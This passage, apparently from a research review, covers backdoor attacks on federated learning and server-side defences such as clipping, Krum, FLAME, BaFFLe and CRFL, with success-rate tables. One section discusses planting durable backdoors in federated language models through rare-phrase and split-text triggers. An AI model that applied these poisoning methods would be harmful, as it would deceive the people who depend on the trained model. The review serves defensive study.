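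Some of the effect may also come from a weakness in clean models rather than a backdoor, since the optimised patch, like Mirage's cluster, might fool a clean model too. Honest training would probably not remove that weakness, which could help explain why the attack lasts so long.

### Sunglasses, colour and the choice of network

*Beyond Corner Patches* (Herath, Zhao and Bagchi, 2026) uses triggers that could appear in an ordinary photograph, whereas an optimised square still makes an image look tampered with. In one experiment, two of eight clients used an image-editing model to add sunglasses to faces and labelled all the edited faces as having black hair. In another, the trigger was a small blue cap above a stop sign.

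The SABLE attack trains on clean and edited versions of the same photograph and pushes their features apart, as FSBA does with a tracker's backbone. A penalty keeps the malicious model close to the shared one, and a step borrowed from Neurotoxin reduces changes to the most important weights.

With plain averaging, the extra steps made little difference. On the hair-colour task with ResNet-18, SABLE's ASR was 81.3%, compared with 77.2% for ordinary training on poisoned images. The steps mattered more when the server discarded unusual updates with a rule called Multi-Krum. SABLE's ASR was then 84.5%, compared with 52.1% for the ordinary attack, but the model's clean accuracy was about ten points lower with SABLE (79.5% instead of 89.9%), which a user might notice.

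These conditions favour the attacker, because a quarter of the clients were malicious and every client took part in every round. Herath and colleagues measured the ASR over the last ten rounds, while the attackers were still active, so the figures do not show how long the backdoor would last. The test images were also made with the same kind of editing as the poisoned ones, so the network could have learned traces of the editing software as well as the sunglasses. Photographs of people wearing real sunglasses would be a better test.

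*Color Matters* (Herath, Zhao and Bagchi, 2026) varied only the colour of the accessory. Two of ten clients were malicious, and the attack tried to turn black hair into blond or blond into black. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for ordinary poisoning without a defence.

| Accessory | Target class | Black accessory | White accessory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | Blond hair | 84.7% | 91.7% |
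| Mask | Black hair | 99.9% | 91.3% |
| Sunglasses | Blond hair | 87.9% | 94.1% |
| Sunglasses | Black hair | 96.6% | 93.0% |

The colour closer to the target class did better each time, by 3.6 to 8.6 points. The pattern was the same with SABLE and a server defence, although one of those results (71.8%) had a standard deviation of 35.5 points across measurements, so its size means little. Like the position of PCBA's cluster, a white mask may make even a clean network somewhat more likely to predict the target class, blond hair.

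The network's design can also affect how well an attack works. *Structure-Aware Distributed Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) covers the whole image with a faint fractal pattern, which repeats at several scales. The attack worked better on ResNet and DenseNet, whose connections skip layers, than on VGG-16 or a vision Transformer, where the ASR was 76.0% on CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues conclude that skip connections help the pattern survive, but the four networks differ in many other ways.

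They also propose that the attacker choose the clients whose models respond most strongly to the pattern. To find these clients, the server sends every client a small set of test images, which an attacker who controls only a few clients could not arrange. In ordinary federated averaging, all the clients train the same network, so the finding may be more useful to the system's designer than to an attacker.

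### Federated language models

Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers. In the word predictor that Bagdasaryan and colleagues attacked, rare phrases made durable triggers because each word had its own weights, and other clients' updates seldom changed the weights of rare words. Neurotoxin deliberately places the backdoor in weights that other clients seldom change.

When a company adapts a large language model by federated learning, its clients may train only a small add-on, called an adapter, and leave the original weights fixed. Every client then changes the same few weights, whatever words it uses. A rare phrase would no longer have weights of its own, so the backdoor could fade sooner. But honest clients would still have few examples that contradict the backdoor.

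Lian and colleagues list split text triggers as an open problem in federated instruction tuning, where clients jointly train a model to follow instructions. If the pieces of a split phrase could activate the backdoor by themselves, as the pieces of image triggers did, splitting the phrase would be risky for the attacker. A common word from the phrase could appear in an ordinary message and expose the backdoor, whereas a white bar in the corner of a photograph is unusual.

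### Clients, rounds and lifetimes

The table compares how much access each attack had with how long its backdoor lasted. The number of poisoned updates is an estimate for attacks where the server picked clients at random. FCBA, a 2024 successor to DBA, gives 14 clients different combinations of four pieces. Lian and colleagues collected its figures.

| Attack and data set | Malicious clients | Poisoned updates | ASR after the attack ended |
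|---|---|---|---|
| One attacker, whole trigger, CIFAR-10 | 1 of 100 | About 20 | 17.2% after 100 rounds |
| Neurotoxin (Lian and colleagues' version), CIFAR-10 | 1 of 100 | About 20 | About 13% after 100 rounds |
| DBA, pieces close together, CIFAR-10 | 4 of 100 | About 80 | 43.6% after 100 rounds |
| DBA, pieces in the corners, CIFAR-10 | 4 of 100 | About 80 | About 72% after 100 rounds |
| DBA, scaled updates, MNIST | 4 of 100 | 4 | 89% after 50 rounds |
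| FCBA, scaled updates, CIFAR-10 | 14 of 100 | 14 | 79.5% after 120 rounds |
| A3FL, limited update size, CIFAR-10 | 5 of 100 | About 50 | Over 80% after 1,000 rounds |

Only the first four rows come from the same experimental set-up. A3FL has by far the longest lifetime and achieves it without a large update.

How long a backdoor lasts can depend as much on the data and the network as on the attack method. On Fashion-MNIST, an ordinary attacker's backdoor lost less than two points in 100 honest rounds on a fully connected network, but about a third of its strength on a small convolutional one. Twelve of the 19 studies that Lian and colleagues reviewed report no results for rounds after the attackers have left.

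In every attack in the table, the attacker controls at least 1% of the clients. That is at least 100 times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider practical for an attacker who edits updates.

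## Defences at the server in federated learning

Most defences for image classifiers need data that a federated server does not have. Activation clustering and spectral signatures need the training data, and Neural Cleanse and fine-pruning need clean samples. Dao and colleagues argue that a server with its own clean data would go against the privacy that federated learning promises. Many federated defences instead try to find malicious updates among those the server receives.

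### Hidden updates and unlike clients

A client's update can reveal private information, such as whether a particular record was in its training data. Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server. In a common version, each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. If the two updates are 0.3 and 0.5 and the random number is 7, the server receives 7.3 and −6.5. It cannot work out either update from these figures, but they still add up to the correct total of 0.8.

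The masking also hides an attacker's update. In *BaFFLe*, Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020) point out that clients are then no longer accountable for what they contribute. The server can only work with the sum of the updates or ask the clients for help.

Even when the server sees every update, an unusual one may come from an honest participant. Biswas, Boutet and colleagues (2026) note in *Your Neighbors Know* that a participant whose data come mostly from one class sends a model that leans towards that class, which a detector can easily mistake for a backdoor.

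### Norm clipping and noise

Model replacement depends on a very large update, so the simplest defence limits the size. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, shrink each update Δ to a maximum length M before averaging:

Δ / max(1, ‖Δ‖ / M)

In the one-parameter example of model replacement, the attacker sends an update of 3.0 to a shared value of 2.0. With a weight of 0.1, this moves the value to 2.3. If the server caps the size of updates at M = 0.5, the value moves only to 2.05. An attacker who takes part in every round then needs six rounds to move it by 0.3, and only if the honest clients' updates do not move it back.

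Sun and colleagues tested clipping, in which the server shrinks any update longer than a bound M, on handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 clients per round. The attacker wanted the model to classify certain writers' 7s as 1s, while honest clients could hold correctly labelled copies of the same 7s. The attacker knew M, kept its model close to the shared model during training, and then scaled its update up to length M. With one attacker in every round, a bound of 3 stopped the attack and hardly affected ordinary accuracy. In most rounds, 90% of the honest updates were shorter than 2, so the bound rarely changed them.

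A bound of 5 on the length of each update was too loose to stop the attack alone. Adding a little random noise to every weight weakened the attack further with little loss of performance, presumably because the noise disturbs the small, exact changes that create the backdoor. Sun and colleagues give no rule for choosing the bound or the noise, and both depend on the task. For example, in *FTA*, an attack paper, the average honest update in an early round had a length of 1.2 on handwritten characters and 0.3 on pictures of clothing.

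Clipping and noise work less well on text. In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020), clipping left three backdoors in a Reddit word predictor with success rates of 60% to 70%. On a set of tweets, clipping reduced the success rate to about 43%, and noise reduced it to about 35%. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that their attack still worked under clipping and noise if the attacker controlled 50 of the 1,000 clients in a round. Settings strict enough to stop the attack also greatly reduced the model's ordinary accuracy.

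Attackers have since designed backdoors that stay within the clipping bound. *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) changes only the weights of rare words. Its backdoor ended up nearly as strong with clipping as without, and its attack success rate was still about 75% under noise heavy enough to harm the main task. *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (2022) presents an attack that anticipates other clients' updates and was built to beat clipping, although Krum and the median can still weaken it. *FTA* (2023) reports that its attack needs only a small update and broke all eight defences in its tests, including norm clipping and FLAME.

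Under secure aggregation, the server cannot clip individual updates because it sees only their sum. Clients could clip their own updates, but a malicious client would not. Sun and colleagues suggest range proofs, which let a client prove that its update is within the clipping bound without revealing anything else about it. Making these proofs efficient was still a research problem in 2019. The server can add noise to the sum without seeing individual updates.

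### Krum and the trimmed mean

Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that a few extreme values cannot move far. Krum, from 2017, gives each update uᵢ a score:

s(i) = Σ ‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖²

The sum runs over the n − f − 2 updates nearest to uᵢ, where n is the number of clients in the round and f is the number of attackers that the server expects. Krum keeps only the update with the lowest score, while Multi-Krum averages several low-scoring updates. The trimmed mean treats each weight separately, dropping the highest and lowest values and averaging the rest. The median is the extreme case of this trimming, where only the middle one or two values remain.

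Suppose five clients send updates of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 3.0, and the server expects one attacker. The plain average is 0.82. Krum scores each value by summing its squared distances to its two nearest neighbours, then uses the value with the lowest score as the update. Here it selects 0.2, which scores 0.02, while 3.0 has the highest score, 13.54. Dropping the lowest and highest values and averaging the rest gives 0.33.

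The client that sent 0.5 may have had the only pictures of some rare class, and Krum ignores it along with the attacker. Krum also gives the chosen update the full weight of the round, so if an attacker manages to send the most central update, averaging doesn't dilute it. *FAROS* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adds that multi-Krum only works while the share of malicious clients stays below a limit.

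*FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) tested these rules against constrain-and-scale, the version of model replacement that keeps the malicious model close to honest ones. With Krum, the ASR was 100% on all three data sets, and the accuracy of a word predictor fell from 22.7% to 9.6%. The median stopped the backdoor on all three but cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.2% to 50.1%.

Krum needs the distances between single updates, and the trimmed mean has to sort their values. Neither can run under ordinary secure aggregation.

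### FLAME: filtering, clipping and a little noise

Adding noise can remove a backdoor without anyone having to find the attacker, but the amount required may ruin the model. FLAME first filters and clips the updates so that it needs less noise.

The filter compares the directions of the clients' models and ignores their lengths, so scaling up an update does not help an attacker get past it. A clustering algorithm then looks for one group that contains more than half of the clients, and the server rejects the rest. Earlier filters always split the updates into two groups and discarded the smaller one, even in rounds without an attacker. They could also fail when attackers planted several backdoors at once.

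FLAME clips the remaining updates to S, the median length of all the updates in the round. As long as most clients are honest, attackers cannot push this median beyond the range of honest lengths. The server averages the clipped updates and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation

σ = λ · S

where λ is a constant borrowed from differential privacy. The noise therefore shrinks as training settles down and the updates get shorter.

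Nguyen and colleagues tested how much FLAME's first two steps, filtering and clipping, reduce the noise needed to remove a backdoor. They used network traffic from household devices, with 40 malicious clients out of 100. Noise alone removed the backdoor only at σ = 0.10, and accuracy fell to 54.2%. After filtering and clipping, σ = 0.01 was enough and accuracy stayed at 100%. On CIFAR-10, FLAME reduced the ASR of DBA from 93.8% to 3.2% and that of an edge-case backdoor from 42.8% to 4.0%. Nguyen and colleagues state that accuracy fell by less than 0.4% in all experiments, but they report a drop from 84.3% to 79.3% in the edge-case test.

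Nguyen and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, in which 80 of 200 clients used different amounts of poisoned data so that no gap separated them from the honest clients. Only about a third of the updates the filter accepted were honest. The ASR was 100% with the filter alone and 0% with clipping and noise added. FLAME no longer works once half or more of the clients are malicious. Nguyen and colleagues' proof that the noise is sufficient covers only linear models, and for neural networks they rely on experiments.

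FLAME compares individual updates, so it cannot run under ordinary secure aggregation. Nguyen and colleagues designed a private version with two servers that must not cooperate to spy on clients. Each client splits its update into two random-looking parts that add up to the original and sends one to each server. The servers then jointly cluster, clip and average the updates without seeing their values. Andreina and colleagues object that this requires large, resource-intensive changes to the training process.

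### BaFFLe: letting clients vote

BaFFLe checks the shared model after each round rather than inspecting individual updates, so it works with secure aggregation. The server sends the new model and about 20 previously accepted models to ten random clients. Each client tests the models on its own data and votes on the new one. If enough clients object, the server discards the new model and returns to the previous one.

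For each class, a client computes two error rates: the share of its samples that belong to the class but get another label, and the share that wrongly get this class's label. It then computes how much each rate changed from one model to the next, which gives 20 numbers per round for ten classes. Honest training should change the error rates gradually, while a new backdoor may cause a jump in one or two classes. The client votes against the model if its 20 numbers lie unusually far from those of recent rounds.

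Andreina and colleagues tested this against model replacement by a single client. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor targeted cars in front of a striped wall. With a history of 20 models and five votes needed for rejection, the clients missed no attacks and rejected 2% to 3% of honest rounds. When the server ran the same check alone on its own data, it rejected 11% to 19% of honest rounds. Each setting had only five runs with three poisoned rounds each, so the real miss rate could still be several per cent.

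An attacker who knows the method can train the malicious model to make no additional errors on the attacker's own data. But the attacker cannot test the model on the voters' data, and at most one in nine such attacks got past the clients in any setting. Up to half of the voters still judged these models wrongly, and Andreina and colleagues calculate that the vote can then tolerate three malicious voters out of ten.

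The tests favour BaFFLe in one respect, because they used backdoors for certain cars or ones that relabel a whole class, and these can affect ordinary images of those classes. A trigger such as a white square in the corner of an image may leave every class's errors unchanged, and honest voters have no images with the square. Andreina and colleagues did not test such a trigger, and they say that other types of backdoor may need a different check.

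BaFFLe also cannot identify which client was malicious, so when it rejects a round, it discards the honest clients' updates too. If 10% of the clients were malicious and the server picked ten at random, about two thirds of the rounds would include at least one attacker. A persistent attacker could therefore slow down training by causing rounds to be rejected.

### CRFL: what a certificate covers

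In Xie, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *CRFL*, the defence comes with a mathematical guarantee. (Chulin Xie also led the work on DBA.) After each round the server limits the length of the whole shared model w, instead of the single updates, and adds noise:

w ← w / max(1, ‖w‖ / ρ) + noise

Here ρ is the largest length allowed. After training, the server makes many noisy copies of the model, and each copy votes on every input.

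A vote count from a limited number of copies is only an estimate, so CRFL allows a margin of error. With 1,000 copies and an error tolerance of 0.1%, the margin is about six percentage points. If 70% of the copies vote "stop sign" and 20% vote "speed limit", the true share is very likely above 64% for "stop sign" and below 26% for "speed limit". CRFL then outputs "stop sign" and computes the certificate's radius. If the two ranges overlapped, it would output no label.

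The certificate guarantees that poisoning did not change the prediction for this input, provided that the attackers' changes to their training samples were smaller than the radius. The prediction may still be wrong. The guarantee also assumes that the attackers poison their data and scale up their updates together in a single round. It does not cover attackers who return for 200 rounds, write the weights by hand, or use a trigger that is too large.

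CRFL changes only the combined model, so it can run under secure aggregation, but the amount of noise it needs is a problem. *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) tested CRFL against F3BA, an attack that adjusts its trigger to the model. Adding enough noise for the radius to cover the trigger stopped the attack but caused a huge loss of accuracy. *A Whole-Process Certifiably Robust Aggregation Method Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) reports a radius of −0.275 for CRFL in one setting, meaning no guarantee, and 4.62 for its own method.

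### Trigger inversion by the clients

Clients have the clean labelled data that trigger inversion needs. In FLIP, a defence from 2023, each client searches for triggers that work on the model, adds them to some of its own samples, and trains on those samples with their correct labels. The clients' updates train the shared model to ignore the triggers. The server only has to average these updates, so FLIP is compatible with secure aggregation. However, it works best against triggers that are small, fixed patches, and a client with few samples may find patches unrelated to any backdoor.

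Biswas and colleagues address these false alarms in ARGUS, a defence for networks with no server, where participants exchange models directly with their neighbours. One attacker among 16 participants raised the average ASR above 60%, and above 80% for the attacker's direct neighbours.

In ARGUS, each participant uses at most one sample per class to search every model it receives for a small patch that makes the model assign images to one class. If it finds one, it asks the sender's other neighbours what they found. The recovered patches tend to cluster in the same place when the model has a real backdoor, whereas each neighbour finds a different scatter of pixels when the sender merely has lopsided data. The participant rejects the model only if enough neighbours report a similar patch. On CIFAR-10 the required similarity is about 0.42, which Biswas and colleagues calculated before training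 by comparing random patches.

ARGUS reduced the attack success rate from over 70% to below 7% and kept accuracy within five percentage points of that of a defence given the attackers' identities in advance. It assumes that all attackers share a compact trigger and that each participant has enough honest neighbours. It also requires access to each neighbour's model, which secure aggregation would prevent.

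### BackdoorIndicator: a planted test task

With BackdoorIndicator, from 2024, the server plants a harmless backdoor of its own. Before a round, it trains the shared model to give a chosen label to images unlike anything in the clients' data. It then measures each returned model's accuracy on this task. Ordinary training should lower that accuracy, whereas training on another backdoor tends to preserve it. The server therefore rejects models whose accuracy remains too high.

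The server does not need to know the attacker's trigger or target class, and the unusual images do not have to come from the clients. But the server has to test each returned model separately, so it cannot use secure aggregation.

### BackFed: the same conditions for everyone

Each of these methods did well in its own tests. In BackFed, Dao and colleagues compared attacks and defences under common conditions, assuming that the server sees every update. In the main CIFAR-10 tests, 10% of the clients poisoned nearly a third of each training batch for 300 rounds without scaling their updates. In the tests in the last column, they scaled their updates up and attacked in a single round. Each value is the average attack success rate (ASR) over the last 30 rounds of the attack.

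| Defence | Fixed patch | DBA | Edge cases | A3FL | IBA | Single scaled round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain average) | 58.2% | 37.8% | 46.6% | 96.9% | 100% | 99.4% |
| Norm clipping | 48.9% | 9.5% | 46.8% | 90.0% | 100% | 0.0% |
| Median | 59.5% | 16.2% | 50.7% | 98.9% | 100% | 49.8% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 42.3% | 57.3% | 100% | 100% | 0.8% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 1.8% | 32.5% | 31.9% | 100% | 75.8% |
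| Multi-Krum | 12.2% | 3.4% | 35.4% | 60.5% | 100% | Not tested |
| FLAME | 84.2% | 49.6% | 58.0% | 99.6% | 100% | Not tested |
| BackdoorIndicator | 81.6% | 2.1% | 24.4% | 17.2% | 100% | Not tested |

Clipping and the trimmed mean nearly eliminated the single scaled attack but did little against patient attackers whose updates look ordinary. Krum worked well against the patient attackers but poorly against the scaled attack. Dao and colleagues explain that the scaled updates are far from the honest ones but close to each other, so Krum may pick one of them.

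The trimmed mean even raised the ASR of the fixed patch by 24 points, which may be partly due to the size of the server's steps. Dao and colleagues found that a higher server learning rate strengthens a backdoor during the attack but makes it fade faster afterwards. The results fit that pattern, as the ASR of the fixed patch fell below 50% after only 20 rounds under the trimmed mean, much sooner than under plain averaging.

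Dao and colleagues gave Multi-Krum, which looks like the best filter, the number of attackers in each round, information a real server would not have. Multi-Krum caught 83% of the fixed-patch attackers on CIFAR-10 but only 26% on handwritten characters. DeepSight, another filter, caught 10% on CIFAR-10 and 94% on the characters. A server operator therefore cannot choose a filter from results on one data set.

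FLAME did much worse in Dao and colleagues' test than in Nguyen and colleagues'. The filter rejected 39% of updates in rounds without any attacker, and in rounds with attackers it caught only about a tenth of the fixed-patch updates. Rejecting honest clients gives the remaining attackers more weight. Clipping and noise should have made up for the filter's errors, as they did in the adaptive test. Dao and colleagues describe FLAME mainly as a filter, so their version may have left those steps out. Nguyen and colleagues had already found this omission in another group's test.

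BackdoorIndicator seems to be the only defence that beat A3FL, but it flagged 99.1% of updates in rounds without an attacker. In rounds with attackers in the A3FL test, about 13% of the updates it flagged were malicious, compared with about 15% if it had flagged every update. Rejecting nearly every update keeps out the backdoor but also limits what the model learns. Without an attack, the final accuracy was 61.3%, compared with 74.8% for plain averaging.

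No defence in the table had any effect on IBA, an attack that trains a small network to generate its trigger. Its ASR was as high as 60% before any malicious client had poisoned the model. The trigger is therefore partly an adversarial example, and filtering updates cannot remove a weakness that honest training produces. The same may be true of A3FL's trigger. A3FL's original code allowed impossible pixel values, and Dao and colleagues report that the attack became significantly weaker when they corrected this. The corrected version still reached an ASR of 96.9% without a defence.

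Norm clipping is still useful against the single scaled update, which may be the more relevant threat to a large phone network, and it lowers accuracy by only 1.5 points.

### Defences from 2026

Newer filters try to find malicious updates that resemble honest ones. Wehbi and colleagues propose FedBBA, which projects all the updates onto the line that makes a few of them stand out most, as measured by kurtosis (the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the fourth power of the standard deviation). FedBBA also gives each client a reputation based on its past behaviour, and gives suspicious clients less weight. On German and Belgian traffic signs, the attack success rate was between 1.1% and 11%, compared with 23% to 76% for two other recent defences, and ordinary accuracy was about 95% to 98%.

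Kurtosis works best for detecting rare attackers. If one update in ten differs from nine identical ones, the kurtosis is about 8, well above the 3 of a bell curve. If thirty updates form two groups of identical updates, ten in one and twenty in the other, it is only 1.5, so a search for high values could miss the line that separates them. Yet Wehbi and colleagues show an example with ten attackers among 30 clients where the projection clearly separates the two groups. The reputation also depends on clients returning often, as hospitals would, because a phone that the server selects once a year has hardly any history.

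FAROS, Hu and colleagues' method, exaggerates the differences between updates before clustering them. It raises each normalised value to a power, so with a power of 2, values of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.81 and 0.01. When the updates are very similar, which may mean that a careful attacker is imitating the others, FAROS uses a higher power. When they are spread out, it uses a lower one to avoid penalising honest clients with unusual data. Hu and colleagues report that FAROS outperforms existing defences. But an attacker who controls two clients might use one to send an extreme update, which would increase the spread and lower the power, making the other client harder to detect. Both FedBBA and FAROS need access to individual updates.

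*FL-PBM* (Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues, 2026) moves the defence to the clients' data, which makes it compatible with secure aggregation. Before training, a program on each client groups the images by their main features, removes the most suspicious ones and blurs the doubtful ones to damage any trigger. The method reduced the ASR by up to 95% compared with plain averaging, and clean accuracy stayed above 90% in most experiments.

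FL-PBM runs its data-cleaning program in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor that the device's owner cannot alter, because an attacker would otherwise switch the program off. This could stop a client from passing on poisoned data, perhaps without knowing it. To stop model replacement, the client would also have to train the model and send the update inside the protected environment. Otherwise the attacker could let the program clean the data and then send a different model.
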